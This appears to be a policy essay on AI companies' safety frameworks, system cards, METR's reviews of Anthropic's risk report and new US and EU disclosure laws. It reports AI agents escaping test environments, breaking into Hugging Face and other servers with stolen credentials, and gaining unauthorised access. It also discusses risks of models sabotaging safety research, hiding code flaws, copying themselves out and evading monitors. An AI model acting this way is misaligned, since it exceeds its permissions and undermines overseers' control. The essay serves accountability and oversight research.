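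*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* identifies twelve companies with a published framework and six signatories without one: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Ten of the twelve companies with frameworks were among the original sixteen signatories, and the other two, Magic and NVIDIA, joined later.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) gives a more recent count for nine large developers, seven of which had signed the commitments. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI had published frameworks, but Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) still had not, almost 16 months after the deadline. The index reports that Anthropic has substantially implemented its framework, but it relies on Anthropic's own survey answer for this.

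In a statement quoted in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights and let customers add the safety controls they need. That may be a fair complaint about some grades, but it doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published the framework it promised. Mistral has signed the EU's code of practice for AI models, which requires companies to give regulators a framework, so one may exist that the public can't read. The index describes Z.ai as deferring to government regulation.

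### Frameworks that became looser

xAI published a draft of its safety framework by the February 2025 deadline, then changed some of its commitments in the final version, published six months later in August. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the draft committed xAI to having outsiders test its safeguards, and the final version did not. xAI also promised in the draft to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases, but in the final version it said only that it "may" do so.

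xAI also removed specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. Between the two versions it had released Grok 4, whose results on cyberattack tests exceeded the thresholds in the draft. The timing looks bad, but it doesn't prove that xAI changed the thresholds to accommodate the model. Companies can learn that a threshold was badly chosen, and xAI had called the first version a draft. It gave no clear justification that would let readers judge.

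Google DeepMind's revision was more mixed. Its earlier framework set a threshold for AI that substantially speeds up AI research, with a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. The new framework removed the number and compared progress only with "historical rates". It also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function" and allowed the company to consider how much risk a model would add to that from competitors' models. But it also extended coverage to harmful manipulation and to models used inside the company. Counting the risks covered would therefore show an improvement, even though the weaker wording made it harder to check whether Google had kept its commitments. The assessors again found no clear explanation for that wording.

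In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on its own if a model became too dangerous for its safeguards, and it published extensive reasons for the change. One argument for more flexible commitments is that rigid ones can distort a company's judgement of risk, because a company that must stop work once it finds a danger has a reason not to find it. This is a serious argument, but the change also removed the commitment that would have been most burdensome for Anthropic to keep.

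By July 2026, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, according to the Future of Life Institute. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risks, and Axios notes that several of its reviewers share those concerns. That may well affect the grades it gives, but anyone can check its claim about the pledges by comparing the old and new wording of the companies' frameworks.

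### Models released before their safety reports

Early in 2025, OpenAI released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, and published its system card weeks later. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro that March and called it its most capable model yet. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reported that the model still had no model card (Google's name for a system card) on 9 April. Google said that it had tested the model before release and that the report was "forthcoming", but it did not answer questions about whether British or American government evaluators had also tested it. It published a model card later that month.

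In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its draft framework had promised to share the results of safety tests. The company published a model card in August. The delay matters because people need the model card at launch to decide whether to use a new model or object to its release.

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and the more powerful GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026, but the system card covered only Thinking. Mahajan and a co-author (2026) first presented this as a new problem in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, then corrected the post after readers pointed out that OpenAI had treated Pro versions this way since o3-pro.

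OpenAI had explained its reasoning for earlier models. GPT-5 Pro, for example, was GPT-5 Thinking with extra computing power to work on a problem several times in parallel. OpenAI considered the tests of the Thinking version "strong proxies" and saved work by not repeating most of them. A Pro version probably doesn't have a new set of dangerous abilities, but the extra computing power could improve its results. For that reason, and because the Thinking version was already close to a risk threshold, OpenAI tested GPT-5 Pro separately on biology. It published no such test for GPT-5.4 Pro, and outsiders can't tell whether it ran one.

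Mahajan noticed the gap by accident, after spending $6,000 to run a biology test on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of the cheaper Thinking version. The Pro version did noticeably better. The two researchers thought it highly unlikely that GPT-5.4 Pro posed a catastrophic risk, partly because OpenAI also filters dangerous requests. They objected that nobody outside OpenAI could see how capable its best system was.

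Disputes about missing reports have continued. In September 2026, The Midas Project said OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised for its Astra models, including one on the danger of losing control of an AI system (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The accusation now carries legal as well as reputational risk for OpenAI.

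A system card can also be published on time but omit information that earlier cards included. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* summarises a report that found Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contaminated training data. The report also criticised Anthropic for adding a safeguard that reduces performance on advanced tasks without explicitly telling users, and found similar steps backwards in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5. A tracker that records only whether a system card exists would miss these problems.

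### What the scores can't detect

These studies measure what companies put in writing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, with results ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. The paper acknowledges that a company could earn points for defining a danger threshold even if it set the threshold so high that no model would reach it in time. A company could also earn points for promising an outside audit, then choose an auditor who lacked the necessary expertise or independence.

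The scores can understate or overstate a company's safety practices. A company that tests its models thoroughly but publishes only two pages about it will probably score lower than one that publishes fifty pages of procedures its staff ignore. The EU's ad repositories had a similar problem, since some existed but were almost useless. Researchers could check those repositories by searching for ads they had seen in users' feeds. But most of the evidence about whether a company follows its safety framework is inside the company, and outsiders usually need to be given access, as METR was when it reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports.

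The choice of criteria also affects the ranking. Meta scored 21% in the assessment of frameworks and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, a site that also considered companies' research and model cards, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Both rankings could be right, because Meta described its threat scenarios in more detail while Google had done more in other areas. SaferAI, which produced the assessment of frameworks, had also helped write the framework that came third, from the Emirati company G42. It disclosed this and published the reasons for every score, so readers can check for favouritism.

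Scores are still useful for finding omissions. A reader can confirm in minutes that a framework names no one who can stop a release. A high score is weaker evidence because a company that knows the criteria can write a document to satisfy them.

### What companies disclosed voluntarily

Companies have nevertheless published a great deal under this system. In 2024 several developers revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used to train their main models, in response to requests made for the transparency index. Since February 2024 OpenAI has regularly reported on how it disrupts malicious uses of its models, and in November 2025 Anthropic described an AI-run cyber espionage campaign. Outsiders would have struggled to discover most of this.

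Some disclosures were also unflattering. In April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not made generally available. According to *Overview: Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, a wiki about the document, the model did better than its predecessors on essentially every measure of safety but posed the greatest risk from misalignment, meaning that it might act against its developers' intentions.

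A strict law might have produced less disclosure at first. Lawmakers in 2023 would have had trouble specifying what a system card should contain, and the companies' experiments gave them examples to copy. Publishing can also expose a company to criticism. Critics could point to the missing thresholds in xAI's draft only because xAI had published it, and outsiders can't tell whether a company has weakened a framework it never published.

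OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body of a serious incident, so readers can't assume that its misuse reports include every serious case. The study of the White House pledges couldn't show how much disclosure was due to them, since some companies might have published the same documents anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that future signatories publish a report within six months explaining what they did to keep each promise and what they changed because of it. Anthropic already keeps a public page that matches its commitments with its actions. Other companies could easily do the same, but those with little to report have less reason to volunteer.

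## METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In 2026 Anthropic let METR, a non-profit evaluator, read the internal version of a risk report, including material the company had left out of the public version. In a review published that October, METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found the company's argument for it inadequate.

### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the models the company had on 15 July. Anthropic published the 186-page document on 14 August and raised its risk rating for "misalignment in high-stakes settings" from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic added that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low".

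The risk is that a model with access to an organisation's systems uses that access, against its developers' intentions, in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic described eight ways this could happen. For example, a model might deliberately do poor work on safety research, hide a flaw in code to help a future model, or copy itself to computers outside the company. The main models covered were Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model that Anthropic considered slightly more capable overall.

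Anthropic made separate claims about misalignment it had already seen and misalignment it might have missed.

| Misalignment | How much harm Anthropic expected | Whether safeguards would prevent a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Already known | Low expected harm | Likely |
| Unknown, and present only in certain situations | Low expected harm | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and present across most situations | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |

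Much of this depends on another claim that the models are unlikely to be good at hiding misbehaviour from Anthropic's checks. If a model can't hide sabotage, a long search that finds none is good evidence that there was little to find, but the evidence is much weaker if it can.

Anthropic supported its case with its experience of earlier models, its tests for misalignment and its monitoring of how staff use the models. It had also deliberately trained some models to misbehave, and their misbehaviour was not subtle, which suggested that it would notice similar behaviour arising by accident. It was less confident in that argument after OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers in July. Anthropic also listed ways it could be wrong, including that models might recognise tests more often than it believed, or that their abilities might change suddenly as they grew larger.

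### What METR could see

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as "relatively lightweight". They based it solely on the internal report, so Anthropic chose all the company evidence they saw. They could judge whether that evidence supported the conclusion, but they could not search internal records for evidence that Anthropic had overlooked or left out.

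METR had more access for its earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It received redacted and unredacted drafts and other material, and it interviewed staff.

Incidents that summer show why an internal report may not be enough. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, as it explains in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

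In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic's staff found a set that the scan had missed. It contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or worse severity. Anthropic apparently hadn't known about the fourth case, so even an honest, unredacted report written in July would have left it out.

The wider search is more reassuring, though it depended partly on Claude. Software picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. A mistake Claude tends to make could therefore have affected both the original behaviour and the search for it.

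Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's check before publication, though they made minor changes to the wording and method in response to the company's feedback. This is good evidence that Anthropic didn't soften this review. But a veto can distort the public record even if no one uses it openly, because readers see only the reviews a company has allowed. An evaluator who expects a veto may also write more cautiously.

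Money is another possible source of pressure, as it is for the audit firms that platforms hire. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. That rule is sensible, but readers also need to know who paid for each review, and they can't learn that just from knowing that the evaluator is a non-profit.

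### Why METR agreed with the conclusion but not the evidence

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. It based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and training against misalignment. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

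These judgements are compatible, because a conclusion can be true even if the argument for it is poor. METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in May about a different section of Anthropic's previous risk report. In that section, Anthropic argued that the risk from AI automating research and development was very low, based partly on a survey of its own staff. METR objected that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

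METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's report if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of any public sign that the model had automated research in an important field. A reader told only that METR "agreed" would have credited Anthropic's report with evidence that METR had supplied.

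METR's reason for agreeing also determines how long its agreement remains valid. Good safeguards might still work on a somewhat more capable model, but if the risk is low because a model's capabilities are limited, it can rise with every new model even if nothing else changes. METR's verdict applied to models from mid-July and came out on 20 October, after Anthropic had released a newer model, Claude Opus 5. The review therefore offered little reassurance about the models people were using when they read it.

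### What the public version left out

METR also saw examples in the internal report that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. These examples led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose we initially put the chance that a model sometimes sabotages its work at 10%, an invented figure, and monitoring then finds no sabotage.

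| If the model were a saboteur, monitoring would catch it | Chance that it is a saboteur, after monitoring finds nothing |
|---|---|
| 90% of the time | About 1% |
| 20% of the time | About 8% |

Readers of the public and internal reports could therefore agree that Anthropic had found no sabotage and still reach very different conclusions. The public version gave too favourable a picture, at least of monitoring.

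Anthropic may have withheld the examples for safety reasons, since a detailed account of how something got past a monitor could help a person, or perhaps a future model, do it again. Whatever the motive, the redactions removed evidence that counted against the company. Anthropic could probably have said in general terms that the missing examples made its monitoring look weaker, without explaining how to evade it.

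The public report was candid about some of Anthropic's failures. ai.rud.is points out that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers against chemical and biological misuse, which it had previously failed to notice. Anthropic also reported that, in one case, agents with access to sensitive resources had run without monitoring. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, gave the company credit for its candour, provided that it hadn't silently left out the worst. Readers of the public version couldn't check that condition, and METR could check it only against what Anthropic had put in the internal version.

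### Anthropic's response and the new terms

Anthropic's feedback on the draft didn't change METR's findings. On 15 October, before the review appeared, the company announced different terms for later reviews, saying it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It also argued that it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see that material instead and publish their conclusions with as much of the evidence as possible.

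Six METR staff moved into Anthropic's offices, with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic gave up its veto over their conclusions. It can still require redactions.

METR published the first results on 5 November. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research.

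| | Misalignment review, October | Research assessment, November |
|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | The internal risk report | The internal risk report and extensive other private data |
| Could Anthropic veto it? | Yes | No |
| Could Anthropic redact it? | Yes, any part | Yes, any non-public information |
| What Anthropic redacted | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

METR learned much more under the new terms, but the public had to take more on trust. The number of redactions is a poor way to compare the two reviews, because an evaluator who sees less has less to redact. METR could at least tell readers that important evidence was missing, and it listed what it could and couldn't discuss. Its earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, carried a more reassuring notice that, apart from cases identified in the text,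 the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

Anthropic said that the November redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a plausible reason, and faster rivals could also make AI more dangerous. But evidence that AI is greatly speeding up research is likely to be useful to rivals for the same reasons it would worry the public, so an exception for such information could cover most of what readers want to know. The redactions also prevent outsiders from helping to interpret the evidence, much of which METR said had several plausible interpretations that both its own and Anthropic's researchers were uncertain about.

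The assessment did produce a public disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is too early to rely on evaluators' private judgement. An accountant can check a company's books against established standards, but nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to escape human control. A company may also have trained its models to do well on the available tests without making them safer. If other researchers can read the evidence, they can dispute the method as well as the answer, which may lead to better standards.

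Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that METR is independent enough for this role. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that similar ties would disqualify an accountant, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it gives METR.

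METR's blunt criticism a month later is some evidence that these ties haven't silenced it. METR can call a safety case inadequate, but it still has no authority to make Anthropic improve the case or delay a model, and it needs Anthropic's consent to conduct another review.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Evaluators also depend on a company's employees, who can explain its records and may know about problems that no report mentions. On 1 October 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026).

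The dispute goes back to the break-in that made Anthropic less confident. In July OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to enter the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Korbak said he was told he was being dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR. He replied that "talking to METR" was his job and said OpenAI had given him no more details, as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported.

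In an open letter on 8 October, the three denied that they had mishandled sensitive information. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and they said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. They also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company.

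OpenAI answered the next day that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say publicly what the three had shared or which policy they had violated.

The two sides haven't published enough for outsiders to settle this. An employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still share something the employer never agreed to disclose, and OpenAI has a legitimate interest in preventing that. A company could also use a vague confidentiality rule to get rid of someone who had been too helpful. Outsiders would need to see the messages and the researchers' instructions to tell which happened here.

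The effect on other employees doesn't depend on who was right. The three wrote that communications about their dismissal had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". They are not neutral witnesses to the mood at OpenAI, but staff who don't know exactly what the three did wrong have an obvious reason to tell an evaluator less. The evaluator may not notice, because when an employee doesn't mention a doubt, there is no redaction to report.

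An evaluator with access to a company's records depends less on what staff volunteer, which is a strong argument for the kind of access METR now has at Anthropic. Staff would still have to explain what the records mean. A company and its evaluator could agree on which employees may speak freely and what they may share. Whistleblower laws may not cover Korbak's situation well, since he says he was doing assigned work with an evaluator that OpenAI had invited.

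## The laws that now require disclosure from frontier AI developers

Before 2026, a developer that released a model in the United States without a system card broke no law, though it may have broken a promise. On 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) made safety disclosure compulsory for the largest developers. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect a year later. The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

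### What the four laws require

The three state laws share much of their wording, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine sees them as a common template for the states (*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

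The AI Act's strictest duties begin at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth as much, and have no revenue threshold. Much of the detail is in a voluntary code of practice, which a company can follow to show that it complies with the Act. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, so it had to show compliance some other way.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those above $500 million in revenue | Same | Same | Developers of general-purpose models, with the strictest duties above 10²⁵ operations |
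| **What they publish** | A safety framework, and a transparency report with each new model | Same | Same, plus a redacted audit report | A summary of training data and, under the code, summaries of safety documents where needed |
| **What they file** | Summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Same, plus a statement of owners and contacts | Same as New York | Under the code, the full framework and a report on each model |
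| **Incident deadline** | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under the code |
| **Redactions** | For trade secrets, security, public safety or legal reasons | Same | Same, including in the audit report sent to the state | Allowed in public summaries, but generally not in the Commission's copies |
| **Who checks** | Attorney general, no required audit | State office and attorney general, no required audit | Hired auditor every year from 2028 | Commission, which can demand documents and test models |
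| **False statements** | Banned | Banned | Banned | Fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to the Commission |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| **Start** | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |

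Some failures that researchers found under the voluntary system would now be illegal. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the transparency report before or at a model's release, so a covered company couldn't publish the report weeks after launch, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The act sets no standard for the justification, but xAI and Google DeepMind gave no clear justification for the changes they made in 2025.

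Developers still have considerable discretion over what they report. They must report on a "substantially modified" version of a model, but they set out in their own frameworks how they decide which changes are substantial. OpenAI could therefore argue that GPT-5.4 Pro, which is GPT-5.4 Thinking with more computing power, needed no separate report. A model used only by the company's own staff doesn't need a public report, and the state receives only a confidential summary of the risks.

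The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, from danger thresholds to the security of model weights, but doesn't set the thresholds. New York's law has almost the same list but also requires the developer to describe its approach "in detail". Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, told Forlini that it's "totally up to" developers "to choose what the rules are."

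A company must follow the framework it publishes. This should make frameworks more reliable, but it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording.

### Why most security incidents don't have to be reported

The states require developers to report a "critical safety incident". The Illinois law, which uses the same definition as New York's, recognises four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a person is injured or dies;
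- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and a person is injured or dies;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

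The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how much this leaves out. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part over about two and a half days, but nobody is known to have been hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion, which rules out the first three kinds. The fourth arguably applies because the agents escaped from a test environment, but OpenAI would first have to decide that they had deceived the company rather than merely exploited a security flaw.

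California's AI safety law, SB 53, did not cover the rogue AI attack, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called the omission a mistake. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state in August to strengthen it.

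Developers must report a critical safety incident within 24 hours only if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Most cyberattacks don't pose that risk, but Data Privacy + Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025) gives a cyberattack that a model starts by itself as an example of what the 24-hour deadline covers.

New York and Illinois give developers 72 hours to report other critical incidents, which Pozza, Scott and White describe in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* as a marked departure from California's 15 days. In Illinois, the 72 hours start when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. A company with poor monitoring may reach that point late or never. OpenAI learned from Hugging Face about its agents' attack days after the attack began.

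### The Midas Project's accusations against OpenAI

Within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, the watchdog group The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it. The dispute concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for such models, such as measures to stop them from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project saw no sign that OpenAI had put these safeguards in place before releasing the model.

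OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex did not have it. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company conceded its framework was "ambiguous" on this point and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's system card. The company also acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, didn't find the original wording ambiguous.

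OpenAI's account of what it meant may be true. But a rule doesn't constrain a release much if the company can decide what the rule means on the day it releases the model. New York and Illinois excuse a false statement if it was reasonable and made in good faith, but they don't excuse a failure to follow the framework on those grounds, so an honest misreading might not be a defence in those states.

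The watchdog's September accusation is easier to check. In May 2026, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with the law. In it, OpenAI promised to give every new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of their system cards contained a tier.

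OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework and given Astra the highest rating for cybersecurity risk. It described the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit regulatory requirements. That may answer part of the complaint, since OpenAI did publish serious findings about cyberattacks. But according to The Midas Project, the older framework has no assessment for loss of control, the danger that the Hugging Face attack had just illustrated.

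As in Washington State's case against Meta, the maximum penalty would depend on what counts as one violation. If each of the three releases counted once, the maximum would be $3 million. If each missing tier counted, the maximum would be $12 million for 12 violations.

After the February accusation, the California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The state had announced no finding on either accusation by early December.

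### California's lawsuit over loss of control

California acted on the cyberattacks. In late September, Attorney General Rob Bonta said his team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026). In mid-November, he sued OpenAI and announced the case in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026).

In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. According to the complaint, OpenAI said it tested experimental models under strict control, yet removed protections during tests, missed signs that agents had escaped and failed to follow its own policies. The state also says that OpenAI's agents attacked code databases, public information websites and foreign government databases of health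 information, and that in another incident agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. No court has yet tested these claims.

According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. But it allegedly refused to give details of all the incidents. In response to subpoenas, the state received mostly public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

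This is useful evidence about enforceability, because California learned the number by investigating after a victim had raised the alarm, and it still had to go to court for the details. The number is hard to interpret without those details. An agent that briefly reached a blocked website and an agent that broke into a health database might both count as a loss of control, and most of the 80 could be minor.

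The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are much older than SB 53. A breach of SB 53 might still come up, because the unfair competition law also covers business practices that other laws prohibit. But the choice of the older laws suggests that ordinary law against misleading the public may be more useful in such a case than the new disclosure law, especially as most of the incidents may not have been reportable.

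### The federal attempt to override state laws

In December 2025 the White House issued an executive order against state AI laws. The order relied on Justice Department lawsuits and the threat of reduced federal broadband funding, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration would need a court ruling or an act of Congress to override one. New York enacted its final law anyway, Illinois followed in July 2026, and California sued OpenAI that November.

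New York and Illinois can also let a developer report incidents under an equivalent federal standard, if one is adopted, instead of the state's own. Illinois would accept the federal standard only if it also required independent audits. Companies have an understandable interest in one national standard, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for federal regulation in September. It matters to the public whether that standard would be as strict as the state laws it replaced.

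### The European Commission's inquiries

The Commission has not yet formally accused any AI developer of breaking the AI Act's disclosure duties. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission was planning to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over their agents' break-ins as soon as December 2026. The Next Web reported that by mid-October the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models.

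Some lawyers think the AI Act doesn't cover such tests. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market, and OpenAI's agents were running on experimental models. The Commission could answer that testing a model on the open internet, even by accident, goes beyond the research that lawmakers meant to protect. It could also examine whether the developers' released models carry similar risks. Neither approach is certain to succeed.

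American state laws are clearer on this point because they expressly cover a developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model might get around oversight. But the state receives only the developer's own summary and has much weaker powers than the EU to check it.

### Whether a regulator could discover an omission

The state laws require a developer to summarise the assessments it made under its framework, along with their results. The developer in the earlier example, which ran ten safety tests and reported only the eight with reassuring results, would therefore violate these laws if all ten were done under its framework. If it could plausibly describe the other two as exploratory research outside the framework, it might not have broken the disclosure rule, though it could still have misled the public.

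In California and New York, nobody routinely inspects a developer's records for tests missing from its disclosures. The state can learn of them from an employee, a member of the public or its own investigation. New York's RAISE Act doesn't require developers to submit a complete list of tests, but a new state office can add reporting requirements by regulation and could ask for one.

Employees are the most likely source of information, but their legal protection is narrow. Late amendments to California's SB 53 reduced the number of people it protects, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). In Illinois, the Senate-passed version of the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives special protections to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents when they report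 to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. These protections don't cover reports to outside evaluators, so they would offer little help to someone in Tomek Korbak's position, who says OpenAI dismissed him over his communications with METR. Other employees can still rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

Of the three states, only Illinois requires an outside audit of the records. From 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor every year and give the auditor all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of public documents. With that access, a good auditor could find the two missing tests. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result.

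The auditor would have less reason to look for missing incident reports, because it checks compliance with the section of the law on frameworks and transparency reports, and the duty to report incidents is in a separate section. The developer's framework must explain how it responds to critical incidents, so an auditor could examine them through the framework, but the law doesn't require the auditor to compare the company's internal incident log with the reports it sent to the state. DSA audits mostly left out a similar comparison between platforms' transparency reports and the EU's moderation database.

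Even if the auditor finds an omission, the state may not learn of it, because the developer can redact the auditor's report before sending it to the attorney general and the emergency management agency. DLA Piper (2026) notes that the developer has discretion over what it needs to remove. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can, and it cannot lawfully remove criticism simply because it is embarrassing. But officials would have trouble recognising an improper redaction without seeing the removed text. They might obtain the full report through a subpoena or court order, and the law exempts any unredacted copy they hold from public records requests.

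In the EU, the Commission can demand documents from a developer, question it, test its model and fine it for an incomplete answer. If the Commission asked for every safety test of the model, a developer that listed only eight of them would be breaking the law, whatever its public summary contained. Of the four laws, the EU's gives officials the best way to find an omission that a developer doesn't want to reveal. But officials still have to ask the right question, and they have had these powers only since August.

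### One million dollars or 3% of turnover

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York originally set maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Before the law took effect, the legislature cut these to $1 million and $3 million. The comparison below shows the reduced penalties alongside the EU's for a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue.

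| | Maximum fine | Share of annual revenue | Time needed to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, first violation | $1 million | 0.002% | About 10 minutes |
| New York, each later violation | $3 million | 0.006% | About half an hour |
| EU AI Act | $1.5 billion | 3% | About 11 days |

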